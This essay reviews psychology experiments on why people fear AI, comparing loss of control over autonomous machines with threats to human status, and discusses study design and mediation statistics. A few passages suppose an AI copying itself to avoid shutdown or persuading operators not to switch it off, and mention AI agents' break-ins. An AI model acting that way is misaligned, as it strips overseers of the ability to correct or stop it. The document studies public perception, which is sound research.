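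The experiments also did not separate autonomy from privacy. A shopping app that needs no instructions may be able to find out what its users want without asking, and users may object more to the loss of privacy than to the autonomy. In both ShopWise experiments, people also thought the more autonomous version was less aligned with their interests, so part of its effect may come from distrust of the developers. ChatBanker's autonomy did not significantly change how aligned people thought it was with their interests, but it still increased conspiracy beliefs, though by less than ShopWise's did.

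The researchers expected autonomy to have a stronger effect in the US than in China, because Americans were more concerned about privacy, but they found no significant difference. However, whose interests ShopWise served explained about 14% of the variation in conspiracy beliefs in China, compared with 1% in the US.

### Why a smarter machine may not seem more dangerous

Loss of control is most worrying if an AI is very capable, because one that can outthink everybody might be impossible to stop. Yet people often don't become much more afraid when they learn that an AI has become superhumanly intelligent. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) found one reason: people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral as well.

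The researchers ran nine studies with about 3,900 people, most of them British. In the five main studies, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had rated the character's intelligence as very low or extremely high. Others first read that the character was unintelligent, then that a breakthrough had given the character superhuman intelligence. In one study, the breakthrough raised ratings of OmegaAI's morality by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, but raised Tom's by only 0.2.

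Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid harm. They did this because people could reasonably expect a smarter AI to know more about human morals, and might call it more "moral" for that reason alone. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were. Participants expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to have much better moral motivation (d = 1.07), though they expected a larger gain in competence.

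The belief that intelligence brings morality conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, an idea from AI safety research that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Armstrong, whom Myers and Everett quote, compares the belief to wondering how good a chess computer must get before it starts feeding the hungry. Not all philosophers accept the thesis. More capable AI models currently tend to match human moral judgements better, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to developers' safety training. People who attribute it to intelligence itself may therefore judge today's products roughly correctly but badly misjudge a powerful model that hasn't had such training.

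The effect on fear was less consistent than the effect on perceived morality:

| Study | What participants did | Effect of higher intelligence on OmegaAI's perceived danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Rated an AI of very low or extremely high intelligence | None detected |
| 1b | Rated an AI before and after a breakthrough | No reduction |
| 2a | Rated an AI with low or high ability to achieve its goals | None detected |
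| 2b | Rated that ability before and after a breakthrough | Slight fall (d = 0.17) |
| 3 | Rated how much the breakthrough would change the AI | Rise (d = 0.46) |

Three of the four smaller pilot studies also found a rise in perceived danger. Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence has two opposing effects, whose balance varies from study to study. It makes an AI more capable of causing harm, but it also makes the AI seem better motivated. In Study 3, people who expected a larger improvement in OmegaAI's motivation expected a smaller increase in danger. This offers some support for the explanation, but general optimism about AI could also produce the correlation.

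The type of question may explain why the results of Studies 2b and 3 differed even though their stories were almost identical. In Study 2b, participants first rated a very unintelligent AI, which may already have seemed dangerous because it would make stupid mistakes. Participants in Study 3 had to say directly whether the breakthrough made the AI more or less dangerous, which probably made them think about its new powers. They also expected the breakthrough to make the AI more trustworthy, so they could believe that it meant well and still think it was more dangerous.

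If people assume that intelligence brings good intentions, news that AI is getting smarter may not alarm them much by itself. This would help explain why Germans in the survey by Brauner and colleagues rated an AI that "learns faster than humans" as almost neutral, but an AI that humans can't control as very negative. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that conspiracy beliefs went with perceived autonomy but not perceived intelligence, since a very intelligent AI can still serve people well but an autonomous one may not serve them at all.

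### Does a sense of personal control help?

People might object less to an independent machine if they felt in control when using it. In February 2020, researchers in Austria tested this with a video of a robot and a worker assembling a food mixer. In one version, the worker made the decisions and the robot followed commands. In the other, the robot chose the order of the steps and told the worker what to do, though the worker could veto its decisions. Viewers imagined themselves as the worker.

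The more independent robot got worse ratings on only one of four measures of attitudes. But reactions depended on how much control viewers felt. For attitudes to interacting with robots, measured on a five-point scale where higher scores are more negative, the change for each extra point of independence that viewers saw in the robot was

0.53 − 0.10 × perceived control.

The change was almost nothing (0.08) for viewers with an average sense of control, a score of about 4.5. It was 0.27 for those with a fairly low score of 2.6 and −0.11 for those with a fairly high score of 6.4. Independence made the robot less welcome only to people who felt they had little control.

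This fits the control explanation well, but the evidence is weak. The analysis covered only 92 people, and the researchers measured their sense of control after the video rather than manipulating it, so people who already liked robots may have felt more in control. The researchers also excluded nine viewers who did not see the intended level of independence in the robot, which makes the two groups less comparable. A better test would show everyone the same independent robot and give only half of them a working stop button.

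Some people may feel that they lose control whenever a machine gains independence. *Zero-Sum Beliefs in Autonomy Influence Consumer Perception and Use of Autonomous Products* (Goergen, Nyilasy and de Bellis, 2023) studies how consumers see their own autonomy when they use autonomous products. People with zero-sum beliefs think of autonomy as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the product gains, its owner loses. This is often wrong, because a product's autonomy can free up its owner's time. A robot vacuum cleaner that decides when to clean gives its owner a free hour, so she can probably do more of what she wants.

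The same three researchers describe a larger project in a talk, *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*. It includes two surveys with representative samples, three experiments and a field study on social media, with 39,004 people in total. Nyilasy and colleagues report that most respondents held the zero-sum belief and that it made them less willing to adopt new technology. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it's hard to tell how much the belief matters.

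They also report two ways of reducing the aversion: persuading people that autonomy isn't fixed, and aligning the technology's goals with theirs. The second closely resembles what Zhao and colleagues found when an AI served its users. But reluctance to use a product is a poor measure of fear. A man who enjoys driving may refuse to buy a self-driving car even if he thinks it is perfectly safe. Zero-sum beliefs about autonomy also concern a person's own freedom to act, which is separate from whether humanity can control AI or whether machines diminish human identity.

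### How far the descriptions are from losing control

An assistant like Corion, which switches itself on and reads about the weather, is far from an AI that humanity has lost control of. Nobody in the example tells it to stop, so readers don't learn whether it would. The story about its working day even suggests that people do control it, since the boss can make it work overtime. ShopWise may disregard its users' interests, but it serves the company that built it. The Austrian worker could also overrule the robot.

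The experiments may therefore understate how people would react to an AI that is really out of control. If a few sentences about a harmless self-starting assistant raise perceived harm slightly, a story about one that copied itself to another computer to avoid shutdown might raise it much more. But readers might find such a story too much like a film to take seriously, or they might be no more frightened because they already assumed AI could do this. The experiments with Corion, ShopWise and OmegaAI all appeared before news broke of the July 2026 break-ins by AI agents, so participants had to imagine behaviour that has since been reported as fact.

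The bigger difficulty is that an autonomous AI also seems more capable and more like a person. To isolate loss of control, an experiment could describe to everyone an AI with the same abilities, goals and inner life, but tell one group that its operators can shut it down and the other that they can't. Half of each group could also read that the AI chooses its own tasks, and the other half that it follows instructions.

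If people mainly fear losing control, a reliable off switch should remove most of their alarm about the AI that chooses its own tasks, but it should help much less if they are bothered by a machine having a will of its own. A reader who felt that free choice belonged to humans would still be uneasy about a Corion that chose to read about the wind, even if she could unplug it.

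## Experiments on threats to human status

A machine can bother people even when nobody doubts that its owners could switch it off. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied this by telling people that AI outperforms humans, showing them robots that look human, and asking them to imagine machines taking over their work. Participants mostly react by disliking a product or changing their idea of what makes humans special. Researchers seldom asked whether participants became more afraid of advanced AI, so that effect is much less clear.

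### Claims that AI is better than humans

Artisan AI, a San Francisco startup, advertised an AI worker called Ava with slogans such as "Stop Hiring Humans". The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* uses this campaign to introduce four experiments on how consumers respond when companies present AI as superior to people. Participants saw AI presented this way as a threat to humanity, and this perception lowered their opinion of the brand and made them more inclined to boycott it.

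The reaction depended on how anxious participants already were about AI. Very anxious people reacted most strongly, while less anxious people were neutral. If claims of superiority hurt human pride in general, calm people should mind them at least a little. The slogans seem instead to bring out a worry that some people already have. (Researchers can't assign anxiety at random, so the anxious participants may also have differed in other ways, such as having less secure jobs.)

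The researchers also tested adding reassurance to the claim of superiority, and found that it helped to say the AI was not conscious and was better only at specific tasks. For example, a company could advertise software that translates faster than any human translator, and add that it has no mind and can't do anything else. The company would still be claiming that its product beats humans at translation, so losing to AI at one task is apparently not what bothers people most.

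However, the reassurance could address more than one fear. If AI has no consciousness, humans are still unique. If it is good at only one task, humans are still superior at everything else, but such an AI also couldn't take over the world. That gives people who fear losing control of AI as much reason to feel reassured as people who fear losing status. The phrase "threat to humanity" also covers both fears, and a slogan like "Stop Hiring Humans" adds a threat to people's jobs. The American Marketing Association gives neither sample sizes nor effect sizes, so it is also hard to tell how large the effects are.

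### Seeing AI's gains as human losses

Some people may feel threatened by AI because they think that whatever it gains, humans lose. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a poster at a psychology convention, summarises ten studies of such zero-sum beliefs. These studies are about human identity, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues studied a similar belief about autonomy. According to the abstract, zero-sum beliefs make AI seem more threatening to human identity, and people respond by denying AI's competence and refusing to identify with it.

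The effect was stronger when AI was superior and when the task was one that humans and AI share. It was weaker when the task was dangerous. This makes sense if people are defending their status. A novelist could lose a lot of standing to an AI that writes better novels, but few people's sense of being human depends on clearing landmines. A simpler explanation for the dangerous tasks is that people are glad to let a machine take the risk.

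If people protect their pride by denying that AI is competent, as Nathan Meikle also suggested, they may be less alarmed by it. Status threat could therefore make people avoid AI products but worry less about the long-term danger.

Wang's abstract doesn't describe the samples, manipulations or effect sizes. Without those details, the ten studies are for now only a reason to take the idea seriously, rather than the strong evidence that ten studies would normally provide.

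### Robots that look like people

The hypothesis that humanlike robots threaten human distinctiveness builds on research which found that people want their own group to be clearly different from others. Psychologists tested the hypothesis in 2016 with photographs of real robots. In their first study, 182 people recruited by email and on Facebook each saw pictures of one robot. It was either mechanical (such as a robot snake), humanoid (roughly human in shape but obviously artificial) or an android (built to look like a real person). In the second study, 51 psychology students at the University of Trento in Italy, 49 of them women, rated all three types. The table shows average agreement on seven-point scales.

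| What participants rated | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks human (first study) | 1.22 | 2.15 | 4.91 |
| Damages humans and human identity (first study) | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Blurs the line between humans and machines (second study) | 1.73 | 2.72 | 4.47 |
| Damages humans and human identity (second study) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |

In the first study, the difference in perceived damage between androids and mechanical robots amounts to

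d = (3.23 − 2.19) / 1.40 ≈ 0.74,

which is fairly large. It was larger still in the second study (d ≈ 1.2), but those students had seen all the robots together on one page, which makes the differences between them hard to miss. Even so, people in the first study tended to disagree that the androids were damaging, since the average was below the midpoint of 4.

Participants also saw more of a mind in the androids, but it was their human appearance, at least statistically, that explained why participants thought them more damaging. The photographs didn't show what the robots could do, so looks alone seem to be enough to make people uneasy. But one of the three statements used to measure human appearance was "I think the robot looks too much like a human". Because that statement is already a complaint, anyone who agreed with it was likely to rate the robot as damaging too.

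The damage score has a bigger problem. It averages agreement with four statements, of which only one, that the robot "seems to lessen the value of human existence", is clearly about human status. The others are that the robot could damage relations between people, that someone could easily use it for evil, and that it will soon control humans. An android that can pass for a person would be very useful to a fraudster, so people may simply have worried about deception. If agreement with the statements about evil and control had risen by about 2.1 points each, and the other two hadn't changed at all, the average would have risen by

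(2.1 + 2.1 + 0 + 0) / 4 ≈ 1.05,

which is almost exactly the difference that the researchers found in the first study. There is no reason to think that this is what happened, but the combined score can't rule it out. The best-known evidence for a threat to human uniqueness may therefore include a good deal of fear about misuse and control.

### Changing what counts as human

When the AI program AlphaGo beat the world's best players of the board game Go, Santoro and Monin noticed that people often turned the conversation to what AI still couldn't do. They wondered whether people protect human uniqueness by changing their idea of what it means to be human. To test this, they listed ten attributes that humans share with AI, such as logic, memory and language, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as humour, love and morality.

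In the main experiment, described in Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect" and found it in four experiments with a total of nearly 5,000 participants, including one experiment in which participants learned only that AI was improving. Neither Simmons nor Santoro and Monin's own summary gives the size of the effect.

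The AI effect doesn't have to involve a feeling of threat. If a Norwegian reads an article about Sweden rather than one about penguins, and is then asked what is essential to being Norwegian, she will probably think of things that Swedes don't have. That doesn't mean she feels threatened by Sweden. Similarly, an article about AI may just remind people that machines don't fall in love. Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, but people didn't. They considered logic as essential to being human as before, even though machines had become better at it.

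Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find this kind of downgrading. They ran three experiments about agency (the capacity to think and act, including planning and communication) with 920 Chinese participants from an online survey platform. In the first two, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had scored highly in a test of agency, and others read that robots like the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little. In the third, everyone read about progress in robots' agency. Some then read that robots' behaviour proved they had human-like agency, while others read that it didn't, because the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different.

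Xu and colleagues also measured distinctiveness threat in the last two experiments, with statements like "I think the development of robots blurs the boundaries between humans and machines".

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on distinctiveness threat | Effect on the importance of agency to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: high or low agency | 240 | Not measured | Fall (d = 0.59) |
| 2: high or low agency | 350 | Rise (d = 0.84) | Fall (d ≈ 0.48) |
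| 3: agency like or unlike that of humans | 330 | Rise (d = 1.39) | Fall (d ≈ 0.23) |

A third group in Experiment 1, which read nothing, rated agency as more important than did the group that read about highly capable robots (d = 0.46). This suggests that the text about capable robots lowered the ratings, rather than the text about Roombas raising them.

These effects are reasonably consistent, but the scale makes them hard to interpret. Participants rated each ability from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"). Someone who learns that ChatGPT is good at planning might decide that planning is now essential for robots, and rate it lower, without thinking that it matters any less to humans. Santoro and Monin asked only how essential each attribute was to being human, which could explain why they found no downgrading. Xu and colleagues instead attribute such conflicts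 to earlier studies' use of abilities that people have long considered common to humans and machines, such as computation. That may be part of the explanation, but Santoro and Monin's list also included language and logic.

Distinctiveness threat also explains less than the abstract by Xu and colleagues suggests. In Experiment 2, the text about capable robots lowered ratings of agency's importance by 0.42 points, and distinctiveness threat accounted for only 0.08 points of this drop, about a fifth, in their statistical model. In Experiment 3, a very large increase in the threat led to only a small change in the ratings. People seem to notice readily that the boundary between humans and robots is blurring, but this doesn't change their idea of humanity much.

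AI can also lead people to see humans as more like machines, whereas in the AI effect they emphasise the difference. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people see a humanlike mind in AI agents with social and emotional abilities, and then judge actual people, particularly employees, to be less human. This may not involve a threat. In a comparison of 80 people in the accompanying *Methodological Details Appendix*, the high and low conditions had almost the same average for realistic and identity threat combined (2.81 and 2.84). With so few participants, the comparison could easily have missed a small or even a nearly medium-sized effect.

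Results are more consistent for art. *Defending humankind* describes four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as AI-made. The researchers interpret this as a defence of artistic creativity, one of the last things that people consider uniquely human. Another team found the same bias in five experiments and two pilot studies, so it is probably real. In those experiments, people also preferred works that seemed to have taken more effort, so the bias may reflect the value they place on effort rather than a desire to defend human uniqueness.

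### Losing one's work to a machine

Comparing losing work to a machine with losing it to another person can separate the loss of worth from the loss of income, since the loss of income is the same. It isn't obvious which should hurt more. An accountant replaced by a better accountant may feel inadequate, while hardly anyone feels stupid for adding more slowly than a spreadsheet. But the other accountant's success at least confirms that accountants are valuable. If software replaces her, the skill she spent years learning may seem worthless.

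*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) compares machines with people in a milder situation, getting help at work. In one of its two experiments, participants read a vignette in which the helper was either ChatGPT or a human colleague. They had asked for the help in some versions but not in others. The researchers measured self-threat (a threat to a person's view of herself) and willingness to accept the help and to use it in future.

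Researchers have argued that proactive AI help can backfire by threatening people's sense of competence. This is plausible because unrequested help can imply that someone isn't up to the job. Help from colleagues can irritate people for the same reason, so the comparison with human help matters. A worker who turns off an AI assistant that intervenes too often may be protecting her sense of competence, even if she doesn't think AI is dangerous.

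In four Chinese experiments from 2023, advertising slogans presented the same AI products either as substitutes for people or as helpers. Consumers preferred the products when they were presented as helpers, which the researchers attributed to a weaker threat to identity. But a substitute also threatens income, and a helper leaves the user in charge. The preference therefore fits the control explanation about as well as the status explanation.

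### Robot threat and social hierarchy

Threats from machines can also change how people think about other people. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes three Chinese experiments by Feng Yu of Wuhan University and his colleagues. The researchers expected people who feel they are losing control over their lives to want a more orderly society, and so to prefer strict hierarchies where everybody's rank is clear.

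In the first experiment, 270 people read an article called either "Robots: Replacing Human Labor?" or "Robots: Just a Fad?". Those who read about robots taking jobs felt less control over their lives, and people who felt less control preferred hierarchy more strongly.

In the second experiment, 400 people read one of the same articles and then wrote about either an ordinary routine or a time when they had felt in control. The threatening article increased the preference for hierarchy among people who wrote about a routine, but not among those who wrote about being in control. This is better evidence than the first experiment because the researchers themselves changed participants' sense of control. However, a memory of being in control is often also a memory of doing something well, so writing about it may have restored participants' sense of worth as much as their sense of control.

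In the third experiment, 458 people watched videos of robots either performing tasks such as opening doors or struggling with them. They also read an essay describing society as either well prepared for AI or disordered and lacking the necessary laws. Seeing the robots succeed increased the preference for hierarchy only among people who had read about a disordered society. Yu concludes that reliable regulation of robots could prevent such side effects. That may be right, but the reassuring essay could also have worked by making the robots themselves seem less threatening.

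Dolan gives no effect sizes. All the participants were Chinese, and Yu points out that Chinese culture is relatively accepting of hierarchy, so the results may not apply in Western countries. Control in these experiments also means a person's control over her own life, not humanity's control over machines.

Other studies conflict on how machines affect relations between people. *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2024) reports that feeling threatened by robots makes people less inclined to help others, especially members of other groups. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes a study in which people who imagined a robot taking their job were more likely to decide that immigrant workers should lose theirs first. But *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* cites earlier findings that automation reduces prejudice, because the presence of machines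 reminds people that they are all human.

Advances in AI could lead people to see immigrants as rivals if they are thinking about a limited number of jobs, or as fellow humans if they are thinking about what separates humans from machines. Which reaction is stronger probably depends on whether a news story presents AI as a threat to jobs or to humanity.

### Fear of advanced AI or dislike of products?

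Like reluctance to buy a self-driving car, most of the reactions in these experiments don't require fear of AI. A man might boycott Artisan only because he finds its slogan insulting, while a person who is terrified of superintelligence may still enjoy AI art. Brand ratings and art preferences are therefore poor evidence that status threat drives public alarm, but they don't count against the idea either.

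The two outcomes closest to alarm are the perceived threat to humanity in the marketing experiments and the damage score in the 2016 robot studies. Both rose, but neither measure separates injured pride from fear of harm. Zhao and colleagues asked people directly how much an AI made them fear for society, and this fear was usually greater when the AI was more autonomous. The control explanation therefore has more direct experimental support. Some of that advantage may only reflect which questions researchers asked, since those who study status have mostly been interested in consumers and identity.

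People's defences against status threat make it even harder to predict how alarmed they will be. If they can restore their sense of being special by valuing love and humour more, they may not stay uneasy enough to become afraid. Xu and colleagues think these defences could stop working if robots learn to imitate everything about humans, and that people might then become hostile to the technology, but their experiments didn't test this.

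Alternatively, people may get used to the threat. The 2016 studies used photographs of robots that few participants would ever encounter, and Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made it familiar. Santoro and Monin ask whether regular users still feel threatened by new advances. If the threat fades with familiarity, it could explain a burst of unease after each breakthrough better than lasting alarm. In Pew's polls, concern about AI in daily life jumped as ChatGPT spread and then stayed high for three years, but new breakthroughs during that time could have renewed the threat before it faded.

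## Studies that compare loss of control with human status

Experiments on AI autonomy and experiments on human status have mostly used different participants, machines and questions, so comparing their results can't show which threat alarms people more. A few studies that measured both in the same people suggest that making a machine harder to control also makes it seem more of a threat to human identity. Opposition is often more closely linked to fears about jobs and safety than to fears about identity, but that doesn't establish which fear causes the opposition.

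### Robots that can disregard orders

Złotowski and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They showed people in the US a video of robots performing various tasks. One version presented the robots as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and the other as able only to follow commands. Robots that can disregard commands are closer to loss of control than Corion, the fictional assistant that switches itself on but never refuses an order.

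Participants then rated how much robots in general threatened human identity and how much they posed realistic threats, such as threats to jobs. The autonomous robots raised both ratings. They also made attitudes to robots more negative and increased opposition to robotics research, whereas Corion's autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans. This may be because a robot that can ignore an order gives people a clearer reason to oppose the technology than an assistant that reads about the weather.

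Both kinds of threat statistically accounted for part of the change in attitudes and in opposition to research, and realistic threats often accounted for more. This is only modest support for the control explanation, because realistic threat isn't the same as loss of control. A warehouse worker has as much reason to fear for his job if the robots obey every command, since obedience probably makes them more useful to employers.

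### Robots that outperform humans

In a related experiment, Yogeeswaran and colleagues varied whether robots were presented as superior to humans. They showed 311 US adults a four-minute documentary-style film about robots that clean, drive and look after the elderly. It included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android made to look like its engineer, or NAO, which has a human form but is obviously a machine. In some versions, the robot and the narrator claimed that the new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the others, they claimed only that the robots could do these things.

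The table shows average ratings of robots in general. The threat scales run from 1 to 7, and the research support scale runs from 1 to 10.

| Robot in the film | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for robotics research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO that outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
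| NAO, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Among viewers of the android, the claim of superiority raised ratings of realistic threat by 0.55 points (d ≈ 0.41) and identity threat by 0.69 points (d ≈ 0.43), and lowered support for robotics research. Among viewers of NAO, it did not significantly change any of the three ratings.

NAO's superiority did not bother viewers, which suggests that people don't simply resent machines that beat them. The result fits a narrower version of the status explanation, in which people mind a machine that both looks human and outdoes them, because neither looks nor ability then sets humans apart. However, the narrator's claim of superiority may have added little, because many viewers would already have known that computers win at chess and that machines can lift more than people.

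Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest another reason NAO's abilities didn't bother people. A robot that looks like a machine may seem more functional, so viewers may have assumed that humans controlled it. They also point out that an android people can't tell from a human would be especially dangerous in a conflict. Both suggestions use control or safety to explain a result that at first seems to be evidence about human uniqueness. The experiment didn't measure how controllable the robots seemed, so it can't show whether the suggestions are right.

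### A personality test in virtual reality

Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, studied the two concerns in a laboratory. They invited 125 people to interact with a virtual-reality character that participants believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. The researchers proposed that such a system feels threatening because it raises an immediate concern about physical safety, which depends on how much control people have over the situation, and a more abstract concern about human uniqueness. In their model, both concerns contribute to a general experience of threat, which makes people more averse to the technology.

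The study tested the model with path analysis, a set of linked regressions. Situational control and attitudes to human uniqueness each predicted how threatened participants felt, even when the other was taken into account, so the two concerns seem to be separate. Participants who felt more threatened were more averse to the system.

The study is too small to rank control and uniqueness precisely by how strongly they correlate with feeling threatened. With 125 people, a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.15. If control had a correlation of 0.4 and uniqueness had one of 0.3, the order could easily be reversed in the wider population. Liebold and colleagues describe their support for the model as correlational.

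A personality test is also an odd setting for separating loss of control from human status. Someone might dislike the test because she can't influence the result, or because she thinks only a human can understand another human's character. And control over a conversation is much narrower than control over AI.

Other correlational evidence gives more weight to status. *Authentic impediments* (Mays, 2024) examined what predicts robophobia, an aversion to robots. The strongest predictors were people's beliefs about robots, including whether robots threaten human identity, are moral, and have agency. The robots' traits had no significant effect. But believing that robots threaten human identity is already a negative view of them, so its link to robophobia is unsurprising.

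Mays also found more robophobia among people with an internal locus of control, the belief that their own actions determine what happens to them. This is compatible with the Austrian study, in which viewers who felt little control over an independent robot welcomed it less, because believing you control your own life is different from feeling you control a robot. For example, a self-employed carpenter who has always run her own life may have a strong internal locus of control and for that reason hate working beside a robot that gives her instructions.

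Two studies from 2026 also treat the threats separately, but they look at the use of AI rather than fear of it. Gabbiadini (2026) showed 138 people a short video that came from either AI or a human and was either flawless or contained errors, then measured identity threat, realistic threat and intentions to use AI tools. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) distinguishes employees' fear of losing discretion over how and when they work from their fear that roles like theirs will become less valued. Either loss can happen without the other. A judge who has to follow a program's sentencing recommendations loses discretion but may keep the prestige of the job, while an illustrator may still work exactly as she likes but find that people value illustrators less.

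### Why superiority and control are hard to separate

Loss of control and loss of status are much more closely connected for advanced AI than they are for the judge and the illustrator. Someone who loses to a chess program can still unplug it, because it is better than her only at chess. An AI that was better than people at planning, persuasion and computer security might foresee an attempt to switch it off, persuade its operators not to do it, or copy itself elsewhere first. So a person who hears that AI will surpass humans at everything can reasonably conclude that humans may not be able to control it.

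People who can't overrule a machine also lose some standing to it, even if it is no cleverer than they are. Similarly, an employee ranks below his boss even if the boss is less capable. This may be partly why the robots that could disregard commands seemed to threaten human identity as well as safety.

Asking people about the two threats separately only partly distinguishes them. In the experiment with the android and NAO, one statement about realistic threat was that "robots pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing", while one about identity threat was that advances in robotics are "challenging the very essence of what it means to be human". Although these statements mean different things, scores on the two five-statement scales had a correlation of 0.65, so people who agreed with one set usually agreed with the other. Yogeeswaran and colleagues still think there are good reasons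 to treat the two threats as distinct, and with a correlation of 0.65, many people could feel one much more than the other.

### What mediation analysis can and can't show

Złotowski and colleagues concluded that realistic threats were often the stronger link between autonomy and opposition by using mediation analysis. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate factor, called a mediator. In the simplest version, researchers estimate how much the autonomy video raises realistic threat, then how strongly realistic threat predicts negative attitudes among people who saw the same video. They multiply the two numbers. If the video raised realistic threat by 0.5 points, and each extra point of threat went with attitudes that were 0.4 points more negative, the effect through realistic threat would be

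0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to videos, so the first number is a causal effect. The second number is a correlation that confounding or reverse causation could explain, because feeling threatened was not randomly assigned.

The order of the questions can add to the difficulty. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* describes a study that measured threats to human uniqueness only after asking people how willing they were to collaborate with AI, so it treats the link between the two as correlational. Asking about threat first would avoid that problem, but the questions might then suggest the idea of a threat to people.

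With two mediators that are as closely related as realistic and identity threat, it becomes harder still to tell what causes what. The figures that Yogeeswaran and colleagues report make this easy to see. Support for robotics research had a correlation of −0.45 with realistic threat and −0.30 with identity threat. Standard regression formulas give the link between each threat and support when the other threat stays the same:

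realistic threat: (−0.45 + 0.30 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.65²) ≈ −0.44

identity threat: (−0.30 + 0.45 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.65²) ≈ −0.01.

Identity threat seems to have no connection with opposition beyond what it shares with realistic threat. It is tempting to conclude that people oppose robots because they fear for their jobs and safety, and that wounded pride has nothing to do with it. But at least two causal stories fit these numbers equally well:

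- Feeling that robots make humans less special leads people to see robots as dangerous, and seeing them as dangerous leads people to oppose the research. Status threat is then the original cause.
- Fear of robots leads people to oppose the research and, separately, to agree that robots threaten human uniqueness. Status threat is then a by-product.

Both stories predict the same correlation between identity threat and support for research:

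0.65 × (−0.45) ≈ −0.29,

which is almost exactly the −0.30 that the researchers found. A larger sample would make the figures more precise, but it couldn't tell the stories apart, because they predict the same correlations among all three measures. They differ about what would happen if someone intervened. Convincing people that humans are still special would reduce opposition if the first story is true and do nothing if the second is.

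Researchers can avoid this problem by manipulating the mediator directly, as in the Chinese experiment on hierarchy that Dolan describes, where some participants wrote about a time they had felt in control. A similar experiment on alarm could restore participants' sense of human uniqueness after they read a frightening text, then test whether they became less alarmed. The difficulty would be doing this without also making AI seem easier to control.

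### A test that separates superiority from control

A more direct study would vary superiority and controllability independently and then measure alarm. For example, all participants could read about an AI that runs a country's electricity grid. Half would learn that it runs the grid better than any team of human engineers, and the other half that it does so less efficiently than human engineers would. Half of each group would also learn that the engineers can overrule the AI at any time, and the rest that they can't. The four resulting groups would then rate how worried they are about advanced AI.

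If only one of the two factors mattered, the average worry on a seven-point scale might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| AI that participants read about | If only control matters | If only superiority matters |
|---|---|---|
| Below human level, engineers can overrule it | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Below human level, engineers can't overrule it | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Above human level, engineers can overrule it | 4.0 | 4.4 |
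| Above human level, engineers can't overrule it | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Both would probably matter, so the best comparison is between the two middle rows, which describe a mediocre AI that nobody can overrule and a superior AI that engineers can overrule. The difference between these two groups equals the average effect of losing control minus the average effect of superiority, so it shows which effect is larger.

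An AI that runs a grid badly is dangerous simply because it makes mistakes, so all four versions of the text should state that the AI has never caused a blackout. They should also be similar in tone and length. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) used a related technique to study AI that helps decide on welfare, taxes or bail. One group read about the benefits, while another read the same text plus a paragraph saying that people might not be able to fully contest the AI's decisions. This kept the benefits the same, but the second group also read an extra paragraph of bad news. The grid experiment would instead give every group a paragraph about control, either reassuring or not.

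Participants also have to believe what they read. Many might doubt that engineers could overrule a superhuman AI, and they would then fear the superior AI partly because they feared losing control. The researchers should therefore ask participants how controllable the AI seems and how much it lowers humans' status. If even people who had read that engineers could overrule the superior AI found it less controllable than an AI that wasn't superior, the text would have failed to separate loss of control from human status.

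The experiment would also have to be large. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a comparison of two groups, with the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. For an effect as large as that of Corion's autonomy on perceived harm in the first experiment (d = 0.28), this gives

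15.7 / 0.28² ≈ 200 people per group.

Finding out which of two effects is larger takes many more. If losing control had an effect of 0.28 and superiority one of 0.18, the two middle groups would differ by only 0.1, and each would need

15.7 / 0.1² = 1,570 people.

Four groups of 1,570 add up to 6,280 people, more than four times as many as in the largest experiment with Corion. If Gabbiadini's 138 participants were split into two equal groups, there would be an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.48 standard deviations or larger.

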